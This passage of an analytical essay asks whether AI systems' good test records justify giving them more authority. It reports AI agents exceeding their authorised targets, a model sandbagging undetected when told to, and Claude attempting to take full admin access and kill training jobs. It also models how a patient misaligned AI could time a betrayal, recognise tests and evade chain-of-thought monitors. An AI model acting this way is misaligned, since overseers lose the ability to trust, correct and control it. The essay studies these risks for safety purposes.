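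A good test record can become a reason to delegate to a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of the company's most capable widely released model, tells customers that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". OpenAI bases this partly on a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. It developed the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

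This is a large improvement and good evidence against carelessness. But zero failures in, say, 300 cases would still be compatible with a 1% failure rate on similar tasks, and would put no limit on the failure rate for very different tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI made a similar point in an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the model's safety document, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

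### Good behaviour until it stops paying

The idea of a patient AI is best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a scenario in which AI gradually spreads into cars, factories and armies. There are accidents at first, but as the systems get smarter, cars crash less and military robots kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a more general AI and test it in an isolated environment, where it becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent. They then release it, with disastrous results.

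Bostrom calls the change in behaviour a treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, cooperation serves its aims, whatever they are. Once it is strong enough, it no longer needs to cooperate. The record in the story is accurate, and accidents did become rarer. But they came from errors of judgement, which greater intelligence tends to correct. Greater intelligence also makes a system better at pursuing its aims, but doesn't correct those aims if they are wrong.

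The AI may not have planned the turn from the beginning. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money, and its performance improves steadily. Then it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to Karnofsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar case, in which an AI eventually works out an inconvenient truth simply because it has become better at interpreting hints. It had not been waiting for a chance to turn. Such a system could pass every test for deception, including a perfect mind-reading test, because until the turn it has nothing to hide.

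Karnofsky describes the version that matters most to overseers, which he calls the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom among his daughters according to how well they profess to love him. Two of them flatter him until they have their shares and then reveal their contempt. During development and testing, people have the power to decide which AI systems to modify, shut down or deploy. Later, AI systems may have enough power to prevent people from ever making such decisions again. Their behaviour might change at that point, and there is no clear way to test for that change in advance.

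Karnofsky compares an AI that might behave well only during tests to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015. The company had programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators discovered the deception by running independent road tests and learning how the device worked. Neither method carries over easily to AI. Nobody should run a test that gives an AI a real chance to disempower humanity, and developers understand neural networks far less well than engineers can understand engines.

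Volkswagen's engines had to detect the test, but Lear's daughters only had to notice whether he still held power. Similarly, an AI that behaves well whenever people could still stop it doesn't need to know whether it is being tested. It can also behave well through its first years of real work, so a long record from real use is no more revealing than one from the laboratory. If the AI gains power with its overseers' consent and its behaviour then changes, the change need not look like an attack. The AI might only give slightly different advice to people who have stopped checking it.

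### When betrayal pays

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem for someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy can do this as well as a friend can, so an enemy may tell the truth until the stakes are high enough to justify a lie, and then use that reputation to deceive.

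A simple version of this idea makes the timing clearer. Suppose that an agent can betray its overseers only once. If it does so in period *t*, it gains *s*ₜ, the stakes at that time. The discount factor *d* measures how much the agent values a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. The agent will wait whenever

*d* × *s*ₜ₊₁ > *s*ₜ

With *d* = 0.9, the agent delays betrayal as long as its authority is about to grow by more than 1/0.9 − 1, or roughly 11%, in the next period.

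Suppose instead that the stakes start at 1, grow by 50% a period for six periods, and then level off at 11.4. Looking ahead from the start, the agent values that final amount at 6.1, so it does about six times better by waiting than by betraying its overseers immediately. It will behave well while its authority is expanding and turn on them when the expansion stops. The overseers will therefore see a spotless record each time they use it to decide whether to give the agent more authority.

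The discount factor reflects both the agent's impatience and the chance that developers will retrain or replace it before it acts. If an otherwise perfectly patient agent faces a 30% chance of replacement each period, *d* is 0.7, and it will wait only if the stakes are growing by more than about 43% per period. Frequent replacement may be a weaker defence than this suggests, since, as Bostrom notes, an AI might be indifferent to its own termination if it expects the programmers to build another with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it draw a false lesson and trust the next system more. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has even less reason to hurry, because OpenBrain asks it to design its own successor.

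In two papers on "starting small", from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson modelled two partners who each suspect that the other may be the kind who cheats. They begin with low stakes and raise them gradually. If the stakes rise slowly enough, a cheat has no reason to wait and betrays the other partner early, when little is at risk. Partners who stay honest through this stage have therefore given evidence that they aren't cheats, and can move on to larger stakes even if they began with serious doubts.

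Applied to AI, this would be a reason to expand authority slowly, but the stakes in the formula are what betrayal is worth to the agent, and overseers control only the authority they grant. An embezzler can use almost any sum of money, whereas a misaligned AI whose aims require enormous resources might gain almost nothing by betraying a single company. Its authority could grow by 5% a period for years while the value of betrayal stayed flat, then jumped once the AI controlled enough to keep power for good. Even at *d* = 0.9, the AI would do better to wait up to 43 periods for a hundredfold jump than to betray its overseers now. Starting small is therefore good at exposing systems with modest aims, which are probably the less dangerous ones.

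### What else the AI would have to weigh

Timing is only part of such a decision. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a fuller account in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). For an AI to try to take over as a rational choice, it must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider a takeover plan in the first place. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Finally, its incentives must favour the attempt. He breaks the incentives down into five factors:

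- how satisfied the AI is with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it values the power it would end up with, which Carlsmith calls ambition
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, which he calls inhibition
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the prospect of trying and failing

In a 2025 essay revising the framework, Carlsmith illustrates it with an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false identity. She would have to lie and steal, and she might go to prison if she failed.

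Some invented numbers show how a promotion could change the employee's decision. Continuing in her job is worth 1 to her. Successful theft is worth 4, minus 1 for her dislike of lying and stealing, and failure is worth −5. With a 50% chance of success, theft has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1, so she stays honest. Because of her good record, her company makes her head of finance, where her chance of success is 95%. The expected value is now 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 5 = 2.6, so she steals the money. Her motives are the same in both jobs, and they make theft worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 75%. Her years of honesty showed only that she wouldn't steal at 50%.

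Giving an AI more authority can affect several of these factors at once. It raises the chance of success and means failure has less serious consequences, because fewer people can punish the AI. It may also mean the AI doesn't have to overcome any inhibition. If developers have trained an AI to be strongly averse to hacking, for example, that aversion won't stop it from using a password somebody gives it. And since doing its job well is also how it gets more authority, the AI can put off choosing between loyalty and betrayal until very late.

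Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover rely heavily on an AI capable enough to take over easily, by many routes. Such an AI would run little risk of failure, and it could probably find a route compatible with its inhibitions. He argues that if takeover is hard, it is much less clear that the AI's incentives favour an attempt. This is a good reason to be sceptical of takeover by an AI that has to overcome human resistance, but a weaker one if people give it power willingly.

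### Can models recognise a test?

A treacherous turn by a capable future system is a theoretical possibility. Researchers can, however, measure evaluation awareness in current systems, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. This ability would help a system behave differently in tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported results from an experimental OpenAI training run. The model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of samples early in the run and 20.6% later on. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, the news site Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning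 at high effort. These percentages come from different models and tests, so they don't form a single trend.

They also count only what a model writes down. Li and colleagues measured models' ability to tell tests from real use more directly. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each one questions such as whether the person asking had a genuine need for the answer. They calculated how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

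That is well above chance but far from reliable. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the question outright. This assumes that the models answered honestly. They did not measure whether a model thinks about tests without being asked, or whether it acts on its conclusion. Their examples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic.

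In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built interpretability probes to examine the internals of six openly available models. They used pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 70%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the probe's reading on each question had almost no connection to what the model wrote.

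A model can therefore carry information about whether it is in a test without mentioning it, and counting mentions will miss this. It is less clear how much this information matters, because test questions and everyday conversations differ in subject and style, and a network might register those differences without representing that it is in a test. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the models' activity towards the "evaluator" side, the models wrote about being in a test more often, which suggests that the internal signal can influence behaviour.

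Evaluation awareness has already affected at least one safety assessment. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The evaluator found that good behaviour in the tests was no longer good evidence of alignment, which is roughly what a likelihood ratio close to 1 means. It did not find that the model was misaligned.

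### Reading the model's reasoning

Overseers can often check a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. A patient misaligned system might write there that it should behave well for now, and companies use automated monitors to look for such remarks. This would help detect misalignment that doesn't show in the system's behaviour during tests.

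A record of good behaviour is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra launched in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text, and takes this as a sign that the problem may be largely limited to tasks requiring little reasoning.

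OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. They show what Astra can do when told to, but give no sign that it does this unprompted. However, OpenAI's standard tests also found a decrease in monitorability, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

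OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But the number of flags would also halve, with no improvement in the model, if the monitors relied heavily on the chain of thought and now caught half as large a share of the misbehaviour. There is some evidence against this explanation, since Forkast reports that monitors which see only the model's actions, and not its reasoning, work better on Astra than on Sol. Real improvement probably explains part of the drop, but fewer flags are reassuring only if overseers have separate evidence that the monitors still work.

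### How likely is patience?

The bleak result of the first example depends on the assumption that half of all misaligned systems are patient, which may be too high. Current models misbehave visibly in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, which a patient system would not do. If only one misaligned system in ten is patient, 500 clean tests reduce the chance of misalignment from 10% to 1.2%.

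Patience is also difficult, because the system has to form a long-term plan, keep to it through enormous numbers of separate tasks and never give itself away. Carlsmith points out that many useful tasks have short time horizons, which would give even a very capable agent little reason to accumulate power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses a related objection, that an advanced AI might follow competing rules of thumb learned in training rather than consistently pursue a single goal. Such a system would probably find it hard to keep up an act for years.

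Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are not persuaded that this makes AI safe. They expect highly capable systems to plan, because planning solves a wider range of problems than fixed habits do. Even a system that followed rules of thumb could seek power, if rules that favour gaining power had been useful in training. They describe their discussion as somewhat speculative and claim only that the argument for dangerous power-seeking is credible. Carlsmith, too, expects developers to want some systems with longer horizons, for example to help a company grow over five years. These systems are also the most likely to receive wide authority, so long horizons may become more common in the systems where they would do the most harm.

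The way developers respond to failures can also make the remaining misaligned systems more patient. When a model misbehaves in a test, developers usually retrain it until it passes. Karnofsky asks whether a model that then shows less deception has become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. In the original example, if retraining made four out of five careless systems aligned and the fifth patient, every system would then pass, and 6% of them would be misaligned. If the developers had instead scrapped the systems that failed, 5.3% of those that passed would be misaligned. Retraining is still better than doing nothing, but the clean results that follow it are weaker evidence than they look.

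### Better tests

Testers can also make tests harder for a system to recognise by varying the tasks, disguising them, or building them from real work. The results from *EvalDetectBench* are mildly encouraging, because a model that recognises tests imperfectly can't rely on that ability to behave well in every test.

A misaligned system that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested, and that fails to recognise one test in 1,000, has a 61% chance of passing 500 tests but only a 0.7% chance of passing 5,000. If all patient systems were like this, 5,000 clean tests would reduce the chance of misalignment in the original example to less than 0.04%, instead of leaving it at 5.3%. A few tests that the system mistakes for real use can therefore provide more evidence than many that it recognises.

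Realism is hard to achieve, however. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues tried this with up to nine messages replaced, and found that how much the conversation looked like a test still depended on which company's model had written the original. They recommend that developers measure how recognisable each safety test is and publish the figure beside the results. Overseers would then at least know how much to trust the results.

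Even a perfectly disguised test would not solve the King Lear problem. A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it will pass any test in which people are still in charge, even if it believes the situation is real. Testers would have to convince it that it had a real chance at decisive power. Karnofsky suggests simulating such opportunities in training and penalising the system for taking them. This might work on systems that are easy to fool, but a more capable one has better reason to doubt that its developers have suddenly left it in control.

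### Evidence from inside the system

Interpretability research could provide evidence of a different kind. In principle, it could detect a patient system that had never put a foot wrong.

Suppose a probe for hidden aims flags 80% of patient systems and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. If a system has passed 500 tests and the probe doesn't flag it, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and the chance of misalignment falls from 5.3% to 1.2%. Even this mediocre probe lowers the chance more than any number of further clean tests could, because it flags patient systems more often than aligned ones.

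Researchers can also check a good record by changing the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which suppressing or strengthening the signals associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its sense of being tested, its ordinary test results made it look better behaved than it is.

It is hard to know how accurate such a probe is. To show that it catches 80% of patient systems, researchers would need a set of patient systems identified by other means, and nobody has one. They can train models to have hidden aims and practise on those, as Karnofsky recommends, but he compares this kind of research to testing medicines only on mice. The probes that Heidari and colleagues studied were designed to detect something much simpler than hidden aims, and they were still wrong fairly often. A more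 advanced system might also learn to arrange its internal activity in misleading ways, although Karnofsky thinks this would be quite a bit harder than behaving deceptively.

A positive result would also put overseers in a difficult position. If the imaginary probe flagged a system that had passed its 500 tests, the chance of misalignment would rise from 5.3% to about 31%. That is far too high to justify giving the system control of a company or an army. But the system would still more likely be aligned than not, and anyone who wanted to keep using it could truthfully say so.

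## How authority passes to an AI one decision at a time

Overseers usually give an AI authority through a series of small decisions, rather than deciding all at once whether it should run a company or an army. For example, they let it draft letters, and some months later they let it send them.

### Five stages

A hospital group might bring an AI system into its purchasing department. At first the system only gives advice. The purchasing manager asks which supplier looks best, reads the answer and places the order herself. She saves some research time and loses little information, because she still reads the bids. If she dislikes the advice, she can stop asking for it.

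Next, the system drafts the orders and the manager signs them. Her department can now handle several times as many orders, but she sees only the finished document and the reasons attached to it, not the bids. Going back to the old process would mean hiring people to handle the new volume.

In the third stage, the system places the orders itself and the manager reviews them at the end of the month. Wards get their supplies sooner, but she learns of a mistake only after the system has spent the money, and undoing it may mean breaking a contract.

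Next, the system gets standing authority. It has a budget and general permission to spend it, and nobody looks at individual orders unless one sets off an alert. Most of the savings come at this stage, because the manager can move to other work. But the group no longer has a routine way to notice slow changes, such as a drift towards one supplier. After a few years, the people who knew the suppliers have left. To take purchasing back, the group would have to train replacements while keeping its hospitals supplied with gloves.

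Finally, the group gives the system authority over other systems. The system tells the stock-control AI what to count, sets limits for the AI that negotiates prices, and approves their requests. It coordinates them faster than any human team could. But the group now gets its information about the other systems through the one in charge of them, and switching that one off would leave the rest without instructions.

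Real organisations skip stages, and many will never go past the second or third. The permission is easy to withdraw at every stage, usually by changing a setting. Returning to the old way of working is harder because of everything people have stopped doing in the meantime, and nobody considers that difficulty when they grant the permission.

### Who decides when a manager signs

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. According to Park's summary in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), they argued that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative.

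At the second stage, the AI already makes part of the decision, though the manager keeps formal authority over all of it. Suppose 200 suppliers could provide the hospital group's gloves. The AI shortlists five, and the manager interviews all five, picks one and signs. She never looks at the 195 suppliers that the AI eliminated.

Suppose 20 of the 200 suppliers run on AI from the same developer, and the system favours them for reasons nobody intended. If those suppliers are no better or worse than the others, the manager would choose one of them about 10% of the time from a fair shortlist. If the system fills all five places from the 20, she will choose one every time. She won't discover this from the interviews, because all five may be good suppliers. She would have to examine the rejected suppliers, and the shortlist was meant to save her that work.

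Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, applies the idea to companies that rent AI from a vendor. The vendor's training limits the system to a range of recommendations it can realistically produce, called the behavioural feasible set. A customer can change the system's recommendations within that range by rewording the question or adding background, but can't widen the range without access to the model itself. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the company delegates judgement to an AI whose limits the vendor controls.

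The model works as follows. Asked a neutrally worded question with two defensible answers, the system recommends the one it favours with probability *p*. The vendor's training lets its behaviour move only a certain distance from that baseline. Park measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To make the system favour the other answer, a customer has to bring *p* down past one half, which requires a distance of at least

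½ ln(½ ÷ *p*) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − *p*))

This comes to 0.51 if the system starts at 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Customers may therefore be unable to talk a system out of an answer it almost always gives, however good their reasons.

Park compared an openly available model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. When the model had to rank the interests of several groups, training changed which groups it put first but did not make it neutral between them.

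None of this is evidence that any of these models is misaligned. The scenarios were artificial, and a system that refuses to recommend an unsafe shortcut is rigid in the way its vendor wants. Park accepts that there is a trade-off between tighter safety limits and flexibility. The finding matters here because unintended aims could restrict the options a system presents in the same way as intended ones, and a customer who sees only those options would have trouble telling which kind of aim was responsible.

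### When it makes sense to delegate to a misaligned agent

People often have good reason to hand decisions to somebody whose interests differ from theirs. Investors, for example, use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models this choice using the overseer's beliefs about three properties of an agent: how close its values are to hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach. Reach is the set of problems and options the agent can access, which may be wider than her own.

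Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision whatever. Even if the agent shares the overseer's values completely, this makes sense only if she totally trusts its beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues take the definition from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*, the overseer must satisfy

E[*X*, given that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

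In words, whenever she learns that the agent expects at least *t*, she must expect at least *t* herself.

A single exception is enough to break the condition. Suppose a developer thinks its AI overrates the successors it designs. When the AI expects a successor to score at least 85 out of 100, the developer expects only 80. If the alternative is an existing product certain to score 85, the AI will choose the successor, and the developer will expect to lose five points by letting it choose. The developer should keep making that decision itself, however good the AI is at everything else.

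Herrmann and colleagues prove an even more demanding result for cases where values can differ too. Once the overseer knew what the agent believed and wanted, the agent would have to share her preference between any two courses of action, a condition hardly any human adviser could meet.

Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. The overseer only has to compare how well she expects to do with and without delegating, given the problems likely to come up. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the effect of reach with boxes of unknown payoffs.

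| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average if opened | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Alice and Bob |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Alice and Bob |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Alice and Bob each face a random box from those they can reach, and leave it shut if its average is negative. Alice can expect (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67, and Bob can expect (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.90. Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, so his advantage of 1.23 comes entirely from reach. If he kept 1 for himself each time, against Alice's wishes, she would still do better by delegating to him. Herrmann and colleagues use a scoring rule that also penalises missed gains, and it favours Bob as well. Alice should delegate even to an agent that wants to hurt her, provided that the worst option within its reach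 is better for her than the best option within her own.

Bob's wider reach can also make delegation much worse. If each decision also carries a 1% chance that Bob opens a hidden box and Alice loses 500, her expected loss from that risk is 5, about four times what she gains from his reach. At that probability, delegation is a mistake if the hidden loss is above 123. Alice therefore has to estimate the damage Bob could do with options she has never had, and her own experience is little help.

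In the model, both parties pursue what they want with perfect consistency, which Herrmann and colleagues admit neural networks often don't do. They also consider an overseer who learns by trial and error which decisions to delegate, and note that this works less well as the stakes rise. Trial and error would work badly against a patient misaligned system at any stakes the overseer was willing to risk, because every trial would go well.

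### Ten grants that nobody would approve together

The hospital group has ten departments, and each manager decides separately whether to give the same AI standing authority. Each grant would save $1 million. The managers think there is a 5% chance that the AI is misaligned, in which case it could cost a department $10 million. The expected loss is therefore $0.5 million, which leaves each department with an expected net gain of $0.5 million. Every manager would be right to agree if the departments really were separate.

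But with all ten grants, the AI controls purchasing, payroll, patient records and the reports that would reveal a problem. If it is misaligned, the group could lose everything, say $400 million. The expected loss is then $20 million, against savings of $10 million. A board voting on all ten grants on the first day would turn them down.

In this example, most of the expected loss comes from the last grant. The first nine grants save $9 million and carry an expected loss of $4.5 million. The tenth saves another $1 million but adds $15.5 million to the expected loss. A manager who knew this would refuse, but she would have to know about the other nine grants and understand that hers completes the set. From within her own department, the tenth decision looks just like the first. In a real organisation, the increase would probably be more gradual, and nobody could say in advance where it would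 come.

Organisations have always spread authority among people who might be dishonest, and they mostly survive because one department head's dishonesty usually doesn't make another's much more likely. But if one copy of an AI is misaligned, the other copies probably are too. If copies of one AI ran ten departments, and each had a 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten were misaligned would be close to 5%.

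Each manager in the example delegated a limited set of decisions, which Herrmann and colleagues show can be reasonable without much trust. Together the managers came close to universal delegation, which requires almost complete trust, and no one asked whether the AI deserved it. Later managers also face a different choice from the first. The earlier savings are already in the budget, the AI has ten good months behind it, and refusing it more authority would not return the department to how it was before the AI arrived.

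### How far delegation has gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of how companies use AI, which 1,719 people answered in May and June. The survey defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

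Those figures measure how widely companies use agents, not how much the agents may do without asking. A company can deploy thousands of agents and still require each one to get a person's approval before acting.

Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, provides better evidence about permission. It originally asked the user before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

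Growing trust would explain the rise, and that is how Anthropic describes it. But some users may have wanted more automation from the start and taken a while to change the cautious default. People who complete 750 sessions in a few months may also have been keener on automation than those who stopped after 50.

Experienced users also interrupted the system more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still paying attention but had switched from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. Intervening only works if the user notices the problem in time, though, and the longest turns were getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes,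 although the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude itself classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, so the figures may differ in other industries.

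The 0.8% figure is reassuring about accidents but is weak evidence about dependence, because "irreversible" here describes single actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The hospital group could cancel almost any one of its AI's orders and still be unable to manage without the AI.

During 2026, people began handing approval itself to machines. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason, meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they are approving. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), although they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage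 points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March as an optional setting in which Claude makes permission decisions on the user's behalf. An automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

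For many users this is stricter than before. Auto mode ignores the broadest of their standing rules, and in Anthropic's tests it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic was testing its own product, though outside firms ran some of the tests. Auto mode is also an example of the fifth stage, since one automated system now decides what another may do. Because it is a default, users who never think about the question still grant it this authority. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

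### Authority inside AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems are the first to use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, and outsiders know very little about them.

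Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, are especially worried that a company might unknowingly use a scheming system to automate its AI research. A system that does AI research needs access to code and large amounts of computing power, and it may help train later models. It can therefore accumulate the resources most useful for gaining power just by doing its job. Their report describes how this could happen undetected, and how a company that got far enough ahead of its competitors could threaten democratic institutions even if its AI did what it was told. The report presents these as scenarios and does not claim that any company has deployed a scheming system.

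Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, and the company has described three actions that auto mode blocked there. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs, which would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of chips.

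Neither incident suggests a hidden aim. Broad permissions are convenient, and human engineers take them too. But a hurried person could easily have approved the first request, and Claude would then have controlled the whole account through an authorised decision. The logs would have shown no sign of a breach.

Competition makes it harder to withhold such permissions. Stix and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which the company with the best AI uses it to speed up its research and so pulls further ahead. Even limited human review could erase a company's lead. As a rough illustration, if review slowed research by one-sixth, the company would make ten months of progress in a year while a rival without review made twelve. A two-month lead, like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*, would be gone within the year, and a one-month lead would last six months. Stix and colleagues also expect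 companies to offer less of their best AI to the public to keep an advantage, which would leave fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

Most businesses are under much less pressure. In the McKinsey survey, only 37% of respondents said AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, and one in five said operating costs were limiting their use of it. A hospital group that kept its agents at the second stage would miss out on some savings but probably wouldn't lose patients to other hospitals. The pressure is strongest on the few companies whose AI helps build the next AI, and they also have the most capable systems.

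### Paying an AI that may be misaligned

So far, overseers have granted authority because they believed a system was safe or didn't consider whether it was. Some writers propose knowingly giving money or property to AI systems that may be misaligned.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill gave more detail on his proposal to pay misaligned AI systems. He was thinking of systems that might succeed in a takeover but could well fail. Developers could give these systems an income, so that they have something to lose. Developers could also offer bounties, such as a million dollars to any system that can demonstrate it is misaligned, or payment for evidence about other systems.

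How attractive a payment is to an AI depends on how the AI values money. MacAskill's example is an AI with a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth roughly a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. The table extends his example to more cautious AIs, assuming that a failed attempt would leave the AI with $1 million.

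| How the AI values total wealth *x* | Guaranteed wealth it would value as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same (*x*) | $500 trillion |
| Every doubling counts the same (log *x*) | $32 billion |
| More cautious still (−1/*x*) | $2 million |

MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. He thinks the systems already tend to be risk-averse, because they learn from text written by people, most of whom are. He also cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that an agent even slightly averse to small gambles would be extremely averse to very large ones.

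The price also rises with the AI's chance of success, which increases as overseers grant it more authority. For the most cautious system in the table, the price rises from $2 million to $100 million when its chance of success is 99%, and to $1 billion at 99.9%. A system that values every dollar equally but has a one-in-a-billion-billion chance should settle for a tenth of a cent. Overseers therefore get the best terms before they have handed over much authority, when they are also least likely to think they need a deal.

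A misaligned system can collect a salary while it waits to be given more authority, but to collect a bounty it must reveal that it is misaligned and give up that chance. The most ambitious systems would therefore probably ignore a bounty if they expected their overseers to give them decisive authority anyway. Bounties should work better on systems that have modest aims or little chance of gaining such authority, and those systems might also know something useful about the others.

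Both sides would have to believe in the deal. An AI can't sue a developer that breaks its promise, and it may suspect the offer is a test the developer has already run thousands of times. MacAskill suggests that independent non-profit institutions hold the money, as some organisations do for people who have had their bodies frozen. He also suggests "honesty strings", phrases that a company promises never to use deceptively. To keep that promise, developers would have to stop using the phrases in tests, even where they would be useful.

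### Companies run by AI

An AI that receives money needs a legal way to hold it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Existing company law does not allow this. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be human.

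Every action by an A-corp would need a digital certificate to have legal effect. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. If an AI caused harm, the certificate would let investigators identify a human owner, who might be liable if the owner could reasonably have prevented the harm.

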